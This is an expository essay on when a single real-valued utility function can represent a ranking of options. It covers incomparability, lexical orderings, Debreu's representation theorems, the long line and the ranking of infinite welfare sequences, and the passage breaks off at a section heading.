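# Can one real-valued utility function represent the value of every option? Large option sets, lexical orderings and incomparability

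## Rankings, utility functions and what it means to compare two options

A utility function assigns one real number to each option in a set, so that better options get higher numbers. Economists use such functions to describe what people want, and some moral theories presuppose one in requiring people to bring about as much value as possible. Anyone who had the function could choose by finding the option with the highest number. Whether such a function exists depends on how the options compare before anyone assigns numbers to them.

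The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells the case as one in which neither career seems better than the other, yet they do not seem equally good. Suppose someone assigns a real number to each career. Either one number is larger or they are equal, so this assignment ranks the careers in a way that the person herself could not. If both careers get 70, a slightly improved law career gets a higher number, say 71, and must then rank above the music career too. Raz thought that this last judgement was wrong, and cases like his are the usual starting point for arguments that some options have no ranking.

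### Rankings

A ranking is a relation on a set of options, and its basic comparison is "at least as good as". For any options A and B, A may or may not be at least as good as B, and B may or may not be at least as good as A, which gives four possibilities.

| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | How A and B compare |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A is strictly better |
| No | Yes | B is strictly better |
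| Yes | Yes | A and B are equally good |
| No | No | A and B are incomparable |

A ranking is complete if, for every two options, one is at least as good as the other, so that no pair falls in the bottom row.

Economists usually assume completeness from the start. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) treat a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire. For each pair of options, she says that she prefers one, prefers the other, or regards them as equally desirable. They assume that she answers every question, and she can't answer "I cannot say". How strong this assumption is depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that completeness is automatic if preferences merely record what a person would choose, since she has to choose something. It is much less obvious if a preference is a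 judgement that one option is better and the options are very different in kind, as in the entry's example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. From here on, "ranking" means a transitive relation, except in discussions of intransitive rankings. If a ranking is transitive, strict betterness and equality are transitive too, but incomparability need not be. For example, two law careers, one better than the other, can both be incomparable with the same music career.

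Completeness and transitivity are separate conditions, as two of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples show. A parent who counts one option as at least as good as another only when all her children agree has a transitive ranking, but it is incomplete because it leaves two options unranked when her children disagree about which is better. If she instead follows the majority of three children, none of whom is ever indifferent, her ranking is complete but may contain a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No utility function can represent such a cycle, because A's number would have to be larger than itself.

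Some philosophers doubt that good judgement is always transitive. The Stanford entry on decision theory associates Larry Temkin with the argument that different features may matter in different comparisons. Speed might stand out between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C, so the three judgements may not be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". On his view, the desirability of a fully described car does not depend on which car it is compared with. There is also a practical argument for transitivity. Suppose a person regards B as at least as good as A, and C as at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she should be willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then to pay a little to swap C for A. She then has A again, but less money.

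People's actual answers are often intransitive. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 questions to their readers, one for each pair among nine holiday packages. Of about 1,300 sets of answers received by April 2018, only 15% were fully transitive. Nine packages form 84 sets of three, and the median respondent answered inconsistently on 6 of them. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent on one triple in which two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone called those two equally good, but some ranked them differently against the third package. Osborne and Rubinstein describe the questionnaire as long and tiring, and remark that people tend to be embarrassed by such inconsistencies and to revise their answers. The result is therefore better evidence about how reliably people report a ranking than about whether the underlying ranking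 is circular. That reliability still matters to anyone who wants to work out a utility function from what people say.

### What the numbers mean

A utility function u represents a complete ranking if u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. Suppose there are four options, where *a* is best, *b* and *c* are equally good, and *d* is worst. We can give the worst option 1, the next worst 2, and so on, with equally good options getting the same number. Then *d* gets 1, *b* and *c* get 2, and *a* gets 3. This works for any finite set with a complete ranking, but some complete rankings of infinite sets have no utility function.

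Osborne and Rubinstein give the same four options the numbers 5, −1, −1 and −17, which represent the ranking equally well. Multiplying each of these by 3 and subtracting 7 also preserves the ranking. In general, any change that always turns a larger number into a larger number preserves the order, which is all the function had to represent. Numbers that carry only this information are ordinal, and the distances between them mean nothing. The step from *b* up to *a* is as large as the step from *d* up to *c* when the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 1, but the steps are 6 and 16 when the numbers are 5, −1, −1 and −17.

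For the same reason, ordinal utilities cannot be usefully averaged. The Stanford entry on decision theory considers two gambles, each with even odds on two outcomes. The first gamble's outcomes have ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and the second's have 0 and 5, so the averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

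Cardinal numbers also carry the relative size of differences, and to get them one needs more information than an order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got it from lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and if she values lotteries by the probability-weighted average of their prizes, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1:

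u(Bangkok) = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾

We could equally well assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, which would make Bangkok 4. The two scales differ only in their starting point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. For any two cardinal utility functions that represent the same preferences, one equals a times the other plus b, for some positive number a and some number b. Bangkok's value is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's on every such scale.

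Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes interval scales, such as a thermometer's, from ratio scales, such as a yardstick's. A two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick, but 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F, because the zero is arbitrary. The traveller's utilities also form an interval scale, so we cannot infer from them that one city is twice as good as another. We also cannot use them to compare how much different people value a city. A second traveller might give exactly the same answers but consider Cardiff only the least bad option, while the first would love to go there.

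### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Philosophers often discuss cases like Raz's under the heading of incommensurability, a term from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers equals the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, and concluded that the two lengths had no common measure. The real numbers now provide one, with the side at 1 and the diagonal at √2. But people could see that the diagonal was longer even without a common measure.

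Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, makes the corresponding point that values can be comparable without a common unit. Even if no unit measures both justice and mercy, justice might be better than mercy with respect to promoting a secure and legitimate state, and mercy better than justice with respect to being godly. Particular acts and policies that bear these values may be comparable too. For example, a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Chang also observes, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection, that one option can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units". Incomparable items, however, have no common unit, because a common unit would settle how they compare.

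Chang names the respect in which things are compared in all her examples, and she argues that every comparison needs one. Calling a stick "greater" than a billiard ball means nothing until someone adds "in length" or "in mass", and "better" is incomplete in the same way. Two careers might be incomparable in how much purpose they would give but comparable in financial security. Raz's puzzle is about comparing options on all the relevant considerations together.

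Philosophers do not consistently distinguish the two words. Chang's 2013 article identifies six ideas that have been called incommensurability. Isaiah Berlin used the word for values that nobody can fully realise together, as when justice calls for punishing an offender and mercy calls for forgiving him. Others have used it for values that do not reduce to a single underlying value, or for values whose loss cannot be made up for by gains elsewhere. Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as interchangeable. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, calls two items incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is the bottom row of the table above.

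From here on, *incommensurable* describes values with no common unit of measurement, and *incomparable* describes two options neither of which is at least as good as the other. Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly, only for options between which no positive relation of value holds. She believes that "on a par" is a fourth such relation, besides better, worse and equally good. Two options on a par are therefore incomparable in the sense used here, although Chang would call them comparable.

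### Countable and uncountable sets

Some obstacles to a utility function involve the size of the option set. A set is countable if its members can be put in a list, possibly endless, in which each member appears after finitely many steps. The whole numbers are countable (0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on), and so are the fractions.

Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers are uncountable. Given any list of real numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals, we can build a number that is not on it. Its first decimal digit is 5, unless the first number on the list has a 5 there, in which case it is 4. Its second digit depends in the same way on the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new number differs from every number on the list in at least one digit, so the list is incomplete.

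*Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, adds to these two facts that there is a fraction between any two different real numbers. The real line can therefore contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals, even though it has uncountably many points, because each interval must contain a fraction that none of the others contains.

### Four things "value is not a single number" can mean

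People who deny that one number can capture value may be making different claims. One is that some pairs of options are unranked. If Raz's two careers are incomparable, no utility function represents the ranking, because assigning each career a number would rank them. Many philosophers also believe that a person can justify a choice only if the option she takes is at least as good as the alternative, so on their view reason can't settle a choice between two unranked options.

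A ranking may also be complete and still have no utility function that represents it. The standard example is a lexical ordering, which compares options on a first value and uses the next only to break exact ties. Some lexical orderings can be represented. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a filmgoer who wants above all to sit far back, and within a row prefers to be further left. Her cinema has 40 rows, numbered from the screen, and 50 columns, numbered from the left. The formula 50 × row − column + 1 numbers the 2,000 seats from 1 to 2,000 in her order of preference, with her favourite seat highest. If both coordinates can instead take any real value from 0 to 1, the same kind of rule still ranks every pair, but no utility function represents the ranking.

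Another claim is that options have an order but the differences between them have no meaningful size. This still allows a utility function, but denies that its numbers are cardinal. When all the options that bear the values are comparable, the incommensurability of those values amounts to this claim. Its consequences are open to dispute. In her handbook chapter, Chang holds that it reduces expected utility theory and cost-benefit analysis to rough heuristics, because both rely on cardinal measurement. In her 1997 essay, she took a less severe view and suggested that cost-benefit valuation could probably work without a precise unit as long as costs and benefits were comparable.

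Finally, a suitable function may exist even if nobody can find it from the comparisons people are able to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that in Raz's case one career is better or the two are equal, but the person does not know enough to tell. There can also be too many pairs to compare, or the answers can be unreliable. Nine holiday packages make 36 pairs and a thousand would make 499,500, and the Paris weekend shows how easily the wording of an option can change an answer. A person's hesitation between law and music is therefore weak evidence about which of these claims is true of her case, because she would hesitate both if the careers were incomparable and if one were better but she could not tell which. Learning more about the careers might end her hesitation if the trouble was ignorance, but it would not rank careers that are incomparable.

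## When a complete ranking can be written as real numbers, and when it cannot

A complete ranking has no incomparable pairs, so incomparability cannot prevent it from having a utility function. Every complete ranking of a countable set has a utility function, even if the set is infinite. Some complete rankings of uncountable sets have one and others do not, which depends more on how the ranking arranges the options than on how many there are.

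### Options that fit in a list

Write the options in a list, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, in any order at all. Give the first option a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and in general give option xₙ the weight 2^(−n). The utility of an option x is the total weight of the options worse than it:

u(x) = the sum of 2^(−n) over all listed options xₙ that are worse than x

Suppose the list is A, B, C, D, where C is worst, A is next, and B and D are tied for best.

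| Option | Weight | Options worse than it | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | C | 1/8 |
| B | 1/4 | A and C | 5/8 |
| C | 1/8 | none | 0 |
| D | 1/16 | A and C | 5/8 |

The formula works for any complete and transitive ranking. If x is better than y, then everything worse than y is also worse than x, so the total for x includes the whole total for y plus the weight of y itself. The utility of x is therefore larger. If x and y are equally good, the same options are worse than each, so their utilities are equal. Completeness ensures that there are no other cases.

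The weights have to shrink because the list may be endless. In a finite set, we could use the number of options worse than x as its utility. But if the options are the fractions between 0 and 1, ranked by size, that number is infinite for every option. Halving the weights avoids this problem because their sum never exceeds 1.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the same result by a different method, which goes through the list once and gives each option a permanent number. The first option gets 0. After that, the option in place m gets m if it is better than all the earlier ones and −m if it is worse than all of them. If it ties with an earlier option, it gets the same number. Otherwise it falls between two earlier levels and gets a fraction between their numbers, the one that comes first in a fixed list of all fractions. In the example, A gets 0, B gets 2, C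 gets −3 and D gets 2. Adding a fifth option would not change these numbers, whereas under the formula with weights it would raise the utility of every option better than it.

Fishburn also needs only that the ranking have countably many levels, where equally good options share a level. If someone cares about a room's temperature only to the nearest degree, there are uncountably many temperatures to rank but only countably many levels, so a utility function exists.

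### Sets too large to list

When a ranking has uncountably many levels, no list can contain them all, but a list of options that fall between the others may be enough to represent the ranking with real numbers. Suppose someone always prefers more gold, and the amount can be any positive real number of grams. Between any two different amounts there is one that can be written as a fraction of whole numbers, and all such fractions can be put in a list.

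A complete ranking has a utility function exactly when some countable subset Z of the options *separates* it, meaning that whenever x is better than y, Z contains some z such that x is at least as good as z and z is at least as good as y. The economist Gérard Debreu used this condition in 1954, and the idea goes back to a theorem of Cantor's about ordered sets.

One direction needs only a small change to the formula above. The members of Z, listed in any order, get the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The utility of x is the full weight of every member of Z that is worse than x, plus half the weight of every member that is as good as x. If x is better than y, some member z lies between them or is as good as one of them. This z adds more to the utility of x than to that of y: its full weight rather than half if z is as good as y, half rather than nothing if z is as good as x, and its full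 weight rather than nothing if z is strictly between them. No other member of Z adds more to y than to x, so x has the higher utility.

The other direction starts from a utility function and finds the separating set. Fishburn's proof runs roughly as follows. There are countably many intervals of the real line whose endpoints are fractions. From each interval that contains the utility of some option, we choose one such option. If x is better than y and some option's utility lies strictly between theirs, then a small enough interval around that utility also lies between them, so a chosen option has a utility between them too. If no utility lies between theirs, x and y are on neighbouring levels, which mathematicians call a jump. Each jump leaves an empty stretch of the real line, and these stretches do not overlap. Since each contains a fraction that the others do not, there are only countably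 many jumps, and we can add one option from each to the chosen set.

*The representability number of a chain* (Giarlotta, 2005) gives an equivalent condition that makes failures easier to spot. A utility function exists exactly when the ranking has at most countably many jumps (pairs of levels with nothing between them) and some countable set of options has a member strictly between any two levels that do not form a jump. A ranking with uncountably many jumps therefore has no utility function.

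### Continuous rankings

The separation condition is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to exist, but Fishburn concedes that it has no simple, intuitive interpretation. To check whether a consumer has a utility function, an economist would have to find a separating set. Debreu's other main result uses conditions that are easier to judge.

A ranking is continuous if small enough changes to two options never reverse a strict preference between them. More exactly, if every option in a sequence is at least as good as x, and the sequence converges to y, then y is at least as good as x, and the same holds with "no better than" in place of "at least as good as". A set of options is separable if it has a countable subset with members as close as we like to every option. It is connected if it cannot be split into two nonempty closed sets that do not overlap. The set of all bundles of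 finitely many divisible goods has both properties. It is separable because the bundles with rational quantities are countable and come as close as we like to every bundle.

Every continuous ranking of a connected and separable set has a utility function. Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso (1993), in *On Non Representable Preferences*, credit this result to Samuel Eilenberg (1941) and Debreu (1954). Suppose that x is better than y. Every option is then better than y or worse than x, because an option that is not better than y is at most as good as y and so is worse than x. Continuity makes the set of options better than y and the set of options worse than x both open, which means that each contains everything sufficiently close to any of its members. A connected set can't split into two non-empty open pieces, so the two sets overlap, and the options in the overlap are strictly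 between x and y. Separability means that some countable subset has members arbitrarily close to every option. The overlap is also open, so it contains a member of that subset. The countable subset therefore separates the ranking.

In a metric space (a set with a distance between every two members), separability is enough, and the space need not be connected. This result covers both divisible goods and goods that come only in whole units.

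Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary. Suppose that an examiner ranks marks from 0 to 100 only by whether they reach 50. Marks of 49.9, 49.99, 49.999 and so on are all fails, but they converge to 50, which is a pass, so the ranking is not continuous. A function that assigns 1 to a pass and 0 to a fail still represents it. Economists therefore use continuity to show that a utility function exists, but to show that none exists, they have to show that the ranking fails the separation condition.

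A continuous ranking also has a continuous utility function, although the formula with weights may not produce one. When the separating set consists of the fractions, that formula gives a utility that jumps at every fraction, even for someone who simply prefers more gold. Debreu's Gap Lemma lets us close unnecessary jumps without changing the order. *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (2010) describes the lemma as central to his theorem and derives it from the standard construction for countable sets. Economists care about continuity partly because a continuous utility function reaches a maximum on the set of bundles a consumer can afford, so at least one of those bundles is best.

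### Why the lexical ordering of pairs has no utility function

The lexical ordering of pairs of real numbers, which uses the second number only to break ties in the first, is complete and transitive, but it is not continuous. The pairs (1.1, 0), (1.01, 0), (1.001, 0) and so on are all better than (1, 5), yet they converge to (1, 0), which is worse than (1, 5).

Suppose that u represents the ranking. For each real number r, the pair (r, 1) is better than (r, 0), so there is an interval between their utilities. If s is larger than r, both pairs that begin with s are better than both pairs that begin with r:

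u(r, 0) < u(r, 1) < u(s, 0) < u(s, 1)

So the interval for s lies entirely above the interval for r. Every real number r gets its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. But only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the real line, because each contains a fraction that no other does. There are uncountably many real numbers, so no such function u exists, continuous or not.

The argument uses only the second coordinates 0 and 1. *New characterizations of completely useful topologies in mathematical utility theory* (Bosi, Daris and Sbaiz, 2024) gives this smaller set as a separate example. The first coordinate is any real number and the second is 0 or 1, so there is one jump for each real number. A yes-or-no tie-breaker is therefore enough to rule out a utility function if the first value varies continuously.

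The order of the two considerations matters, however. Suppose that the yes-or-no question comes first, and a non-negative real amount y breaks ties. Then y/(1 + y) represents the options with the answer "no", and 1 + y/(1 + y) represents those with the answer "yes". The same idea works if the first value is any whole number n:

u(n, y) = n + y/(1 + y)

The second term increases with y but never reaches 1, so no amount of y makes up for one unit of n. If y is also a whole number, this gives a utility function for pairs of non-negative whole numbers. The pair (3, 1,000,000) gets a utility just below 4, and (4, 0) gets exactly 4.

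A lexical ordering of pairs of fractions also has a utility function, because there are only countably many pairs. Infinitely many first coordinates lie between any two, and each must have its own interval of utilities, but countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the real line. Giarlotta cites the general rule that a lexical ordering of finitely many coordinates, each with at least two levels, has a utility function exactly when every coordinate except the last has countably many levels and the last has a utility function.

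Lexical tie-breaking can rule out a utility function even when the options are single numbers. Fishburn ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, with larger distances better, and breaks ties in favour of the positive number. Then 0.3 is better than −0.3, and no other option ranks between them. The same holds for every other such pair, so the ranking has uncountably many jumps and no utility function can represent it. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complains that some finance textbooks had missed this possibility. Fama and Miller, for example, had asserted that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function for bundles of goods, which is false even when there is only one good.

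Banerjee's *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (2018) extends Debreu's proof to rules that compare options by one function of their features and break ties by another. One example ranks pairs of non-negative numbers by their sum and breaks ties by their product divided by their sum. If the two numbers are the welfare of two people, this rule favours higher total welfare and, among equal totals, the more equal distribution. Every positive total can be distributed more or less equally, so a utility function would need a separate interval of real numbers for each total. Using equality only to break ties can therefore leave a moral view without a utility function, even though ranking by total welfare alone would have one.

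### Too many levels, or the wrong arrangement

There are no more pairs of real numbers than there are real numbers, so a shortage of real numbers does not explain the failure. Two numbers between 0 and 1 can be coded as one by writing them as decimals and taking their digits alternately, so that (0.12, 0.90) becomes 0.1920 and (0.13, 0.00) becomes 0.1030. Different pairs always get different codes, as long as each number is written in only one way (0.5 and not 0.4999…). But the code does not preserve the lexical ordering, which puts (0.13, 0.00) above (0.12, 0.90) even though (0.13, 0.00) has the smaller code. The proof shows that every other code must also get the order wrong somewhere.

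A ranking can also have more levels than there are real numbers, and then it can't have a utility function, because each level needs a different number. Cantor proved that the real line has more subsets than points, so any complete ranking of those subsets without ties has too many levels. The lexical ordering of pairs of real numbers doesn't have too many levels, but it still has no utility function.

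Chipman (1960) proved in *The Foundations of Utility* that every complete ranking can be represented by vectors of real numbers compared lexically. Others, such as Rizza, use number systems that extend the reals. The section on values that outrank any amount of another value covers both approaches.

### A ranking that is too long

The lexical ordering of the plane has no utility function because each of its uncountably many levels would need its own interval of real numbers, and only countably many intervals can fit without overlapping. Another kind of ranking has no utility function because it is too long to fit in the real numbers, even though the part up to any given option does fit.

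The standard example uses the ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ... to ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω, and there is always a next one. An ordinal is countable if only countably many ordinals come before it. There are uncountably many countable ordinals. If there were only countably many, the first ordinal after all of them would have countably many predecessors, so it would also be countable and would have to come after itself, which is impossible.

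The *long line* consists of the countable ordinals, with a copy of the real numbers between 0 and 1 inserted between each ordinal and the next. Suppose that points further along are better options. Arias de Reyna and colleagues show that the part of the line from 0 up to any given point has the same order as the real numbers from 0 to 1. A continuous, real-valued utility function can therefore represent the options up to any given point.

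No utility function represents the whole line. For any countable collection of points on the line, some point lies beyond them all, because each point in the collection has only countably many ordinals before it, and countably many countable sets together form a countable set. In any set of real numbers, however, we can choose countably many members so that no member exceeds all of them, by choosing members closer and closer to the top, or larger and larger if there is no upper limit. A ranking with a utility function must therefore have a countable collection of options such that no option ranks above all of them, and another such that no option ranks below all of them. Rankings with both are called *countably bounded*. The lexical plane is countably bounded, since the pairs (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on eventually surpass any given pair, and (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and so on eventually fall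 below it.

These two examples, neither of which has a utility function, also show why Debreu's theorem requires a set to be both connected and separable. If we measure closeness by the ranking itself, both rankings are continuous. The long line is connected but isn't separable. The example with a real number and a yes-or-no tie-breaker is separable, but it isn't connected because each jump in the ranking splits it into two pieces.

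### Continuous rankings without a utility function

Arias de Reyna and colleagues use the long line to prove that every non-separable metric space has a continuous ranking with no utility function. Since every continuous ranking of a separable metric space does have one, a metric space is separable exactly when all its continuous rankings have utility functions.

The proof begins with the fact that a non-separable metric space contains uncountably many points that are all at least some fixed distance apart. If it didn't, then for each n there would be a countable set with a member within 1/n of every point. The union of these sets would be a countable set with members arbitrarily close to every point, which a non-separable space cannot contain. If we call the fixed distance 3ε, then the balls of radius ε around the separated points do not touch.

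Next, we assign a different scattered point to each countable ordinal and give each option a height on the long line. Outside the balls, the height is 0. Inside the ball for the ordinal α, the height rises continuously from 0 at the edge to α at the centre, which is possible because the long line up to α has the same order as an ordinary interval. Height is continuous across the whole space, so ranking options by height gives a continuous ranking. But every countable ordinal is the height of some peak, so for any countable collection of options, some peak is higher than all of them. Therefore no utility function represents the ranking.

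Economists work with non-separable spaces. For example, a plan might specify an amount of consumption for every future day, up to some limit, and the distance between two plans might be the largest difference on any day. Any two plans whose daily amounts are all 0 or 1 differ by 1 on some day, so they are at distance 1. By Cantor's diagonal argument there are uncountably many such plans, so the space is non-separable. Campión, Candeal and Induráin (2009), in *Semicontinuous Planar Total Preorders on Non-Separable Metric Spaces*, mention research on allocating resources over time or across possible states of nature as a source of such spaces. Another source is research on goods that come in a continuous range of varieties.

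The theorem shows that some continuous ranking of these spaces has no utility function, but the ranking used in the proof is contrived, since people are unlikely to value consumption plans by their closeness to arbitrarily chosen peaks. Whether more natural rankings of endless plans have utility functions depends on further conditions, such as how the rankings treat early and late days. The next section discusses these conditions.

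Many continuous rankings have a utility function if the set of options meets one mild extra condition. The condition is that a continuous path of options connects any two options, as it does if we can always mix two plans in any proportion. Arias de Reyna and colleagues cite a theorem of Monteiro's (1987) that a continuous ranking of such a space has a utility function exactly when it is countably bounded. A continuous ranking of such a space with a best and a worst option therefore always has one, even if the space is not separable. The survey *Continuous Preference Orderings Representable by Utility Functions* (Hervés-Beloso and Cruces, 2019) also identifies countable boundedness as the deciding condition in this case.

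Campión and colleagues also conclude that, on metric spaces of this kind, a continuous ranking cannot be unrepresentable by real numbers because of crowding, as the lexical plane is, since every part of the lexical plane is countably bounded. It can be unrepresentable only because it is too long. Crowding is possible again if continuity is required in only one direction, so that, for instance, the options at most as good as x include all their limits but the options at least as good as x need not. They construct a crowded ranking with this weaker continuity on every connected metric space that is not separable.

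### The kinds of ranking that fail

In *The non-existence of a utility function*, Beardon and colleagues (2002) ask whether a complete ranking can lack a utility function for other reasons. They treat equally good options as one level and show that the resulting ordering has no utility function if and only if it belongs to at least one of four classes.

*Long* orderings contain a copy of the countable ordinals, running either upwards or downwards. *Planar* orderings contain a copy of some part of the lexical plane that has no utility function, as every lexical example above does. *Aronszajn-like* orderings are more exotic. An Aronszajn line is uncountable and not long, but every part of it that has a utility function is countable, so the whole line can't have one.

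The last class consists of *Souslin* orderings. A Souslin line does not contain uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, so the argument about fractions that rules out a utility function for the lexical plane does not apply to it directly, but no countable subset comes close to all of its members. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether any Souslin lines exist. Giarlotta restates the theorem with only the first three classes, as do Campión and colleagues, so a Souslin line, if there is one, already belongs to one of those three.

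Aronszajn and Souslin lines come from set theory, and no ordinary account of value suggests either. In practice, then, a complete ranking may lack a utility function for two main reasons. It may break ties at uncountably many levels, or it may continue beyond every countable sequence of improvements (or deteriorations). The first problem arises much more easily, because a plausible rule such as "maximise the total, then prefer equality" is enough to cause it.

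### Agents who can tell only finitely many options apart

All these failures involve uncountable sets, which real agents arguably never face. A person can tell apart only so many prices or flavours, and a computer stores each quantity with a fixed number of digits. If an agent distinguishes only finitely many options and ranks them completely and transitively, a utility function exists.

That inference is correct, but a limited ability to tell options apart tends to undermine transitivity. In Fishburn's example, someone who likes black coffee can't tell a cup with no sugar from a cup with one grain, or one grain from two, and so on, but she certainly prefers no grains to a thousand. If "equally good" means that she notices no difference, a utility function would have to give every cup the same number, including the first and the last. Fishburn shows that in many such cases, when the set is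 countable, a utility function with a threshold represents the judgements. One cup is then better than another only if its utility is higher by more than the threshold.

The fact that people overlook small differences also does not imply that they have finitely many levels. Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference only when it exceeds 100 grains. She can't tell 0 grains from 1 directly. But she can tell 0 from 101, and she can't tell 1 from 101, so the cups with 0 and 1 grains differ in how they compare with a third. If sugar could vary continuously and her threshold were perfectly sharp, every two amounts would differ in this indirect way, and there would be uncountably many levels. Real thresholds are not that sharp, so this does not prove that people have infinitely many levels.

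The objection is stronger for a computer, because it can store only finitely many values. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that choose a path by several costs in strict order of priority. If there are N costs, each a whole number from 0 to M, a single weighted sum gives the right order when cost number i has weight (M + 1)^(N − i). For two costs that run from 0 to 99, the sum is 100 times the first cost plus the second. It gives the right order because it still contains both costs, written side by side, so 37 and 52 become 3,752.

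The weights also depend on how finely the agent measures. Suppose two values, *a* and *b*, each run from 0 to 1, more of each is better, and *a* has lexical priority. If the agent rounds both to the nearest hundredth, 101*a* + *b* represents her ranking. If she rounds to the nearest thousandth, an advantage of 0.001 in *a* adds only 0.101, so a loss of 0.2 in *b* outweighs it. The weight on *a* now has to exceed 1,000, and it has to grow without limit as measurement becomes more precise.

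A more complicated formula does not avoid this. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and *a* can take 1,001 values, each value of *a* needs its own interval for the differences in *b*, so the average interval is less than a thousandth long. As the measurements get finer, that average shrinks towards zero. For an agent who ranks options by *a* + *b*, by contrast, the same function works at every level of precision. So the impossibility proof for real numbers is relevant to finite agents, because although a utility function for a lexical ordering exists at each level of precision, no single function works for all of them.

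Razzaq and colleagues encounter a related problem when they apply lexical priority to continuous costs. A planner that samples paths at random almost never finds two with the same first cost, so the second cost would almost never affect its choice. They therefore replace the lexical rule with a workable alternative, which keeps every path whose first cost is within a small tolerance of the best one found and chooses among those by the second cost. With two costs, the tolerance limits how much the robot can lose on the first. They show that with three or more costs, this procedure can discard the best path and end with one whose last cost is arbitrarily worse.

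### What a lookup table is worth

The formula with weights shows that a utility function exists, but we can't use it to discover how options compare. To calculate u(x), we must already know which options are worse than x, so u(x) only encodes a ranking we already have.

Such a table still saves space, because it stores the ranking of a thousand options as a thousand numbers, far fewer than the number of pairs. We can compare any two options by looking up their entries. But the numbers are only ordinal, and the gaps between them depend on the order in which we list the options. If we list the earlier options as D, B, C, A, the gap between A and the top shrinks from 1/2 to 1/16.

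A formula based on the features of the options can assign utilities to new options. The filmgoer's formula from the previous section, for example, gives the utility of a seat she has never considered, as long as her rule stays the same. Continuity can help in a similar way, because the utility of one bundle then tells us roughly the utility of very similar bundles. But continuity doesn't help with a finite table whose options are separate points with nothing close to them, because every function on such points is continuous, including one that assigns the numbers at random. The finite-agent objection therefore establishes that a utility function exists, but not that it has any pattern that would extend to new options.

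The most convenient form for a utility function is often a sum, with one score for each respect in which the options differ. Fishburn gives a small example in which this is impossible. The first feature x can be 1, 2 or 3, the second feature y can be 1, 3 or 5, and the utility of an option is xy + x^y. More of either feature is always better, and with only nine options a utility function certainly exists. But no sum of separate scores f(x) + g(y) gives the same ranking.

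The options (2, 1) and (1, 3) both have utility 4, and (1, 5) and (3, 1) both have utility 6. If sums of separate scores represented the ranking, these ties would require:

f(2) + g(1) = f(1) + g(3)

f(1) + g(5) = f(3) + g(1)

Adding the two equations and cancelling common terms gives f(2) + g(5) = f(3) + g(3), so (2, 5) and (3, 3) would have to be equally good. But their utilities are 42 and 36. Scoring each feature separately and adding the scores will therefore get at least one comparison among these nine options wrong, whatever the scores.

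## Ranking infinite sequences of welfare

The previous section's example of a continuous ranking without a utility function depended on arbitrarily placed peaks. When the options are infinite sequences of generations, two conditions that many people find obvious together rule out a utility function.

Suppose that there will be infinitely many generations, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that each has a welfare of either 1 (a good life) or 0 (a bad one). An option is then an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Economists usually want a ranking of these sequences to meet two conditions:

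- *Pareto*: if one sequence is better than another for at least one generation and worse for none, it is better.
- *Finite anonymity*: swapping the welfare of two generations gives an equally good sequence.

Repeated swaps can rearrange any finite number of generations, so finite anonymity makes all such rearrangements equally good. This condition expresses the idea that when people live does not affect how much their welfare counts. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that favouring earlier enjoyments over later ones "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

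The condition must be limited to finite rearrangements, because extending it to all rearrangements would conflict with Pareto. The sequences (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) differ only in the first generation, so the second is worse by Pareto. But both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so some infinite rearrangement turns one into the other, and the extended condition would rank them equally.

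### Why there is no utility function

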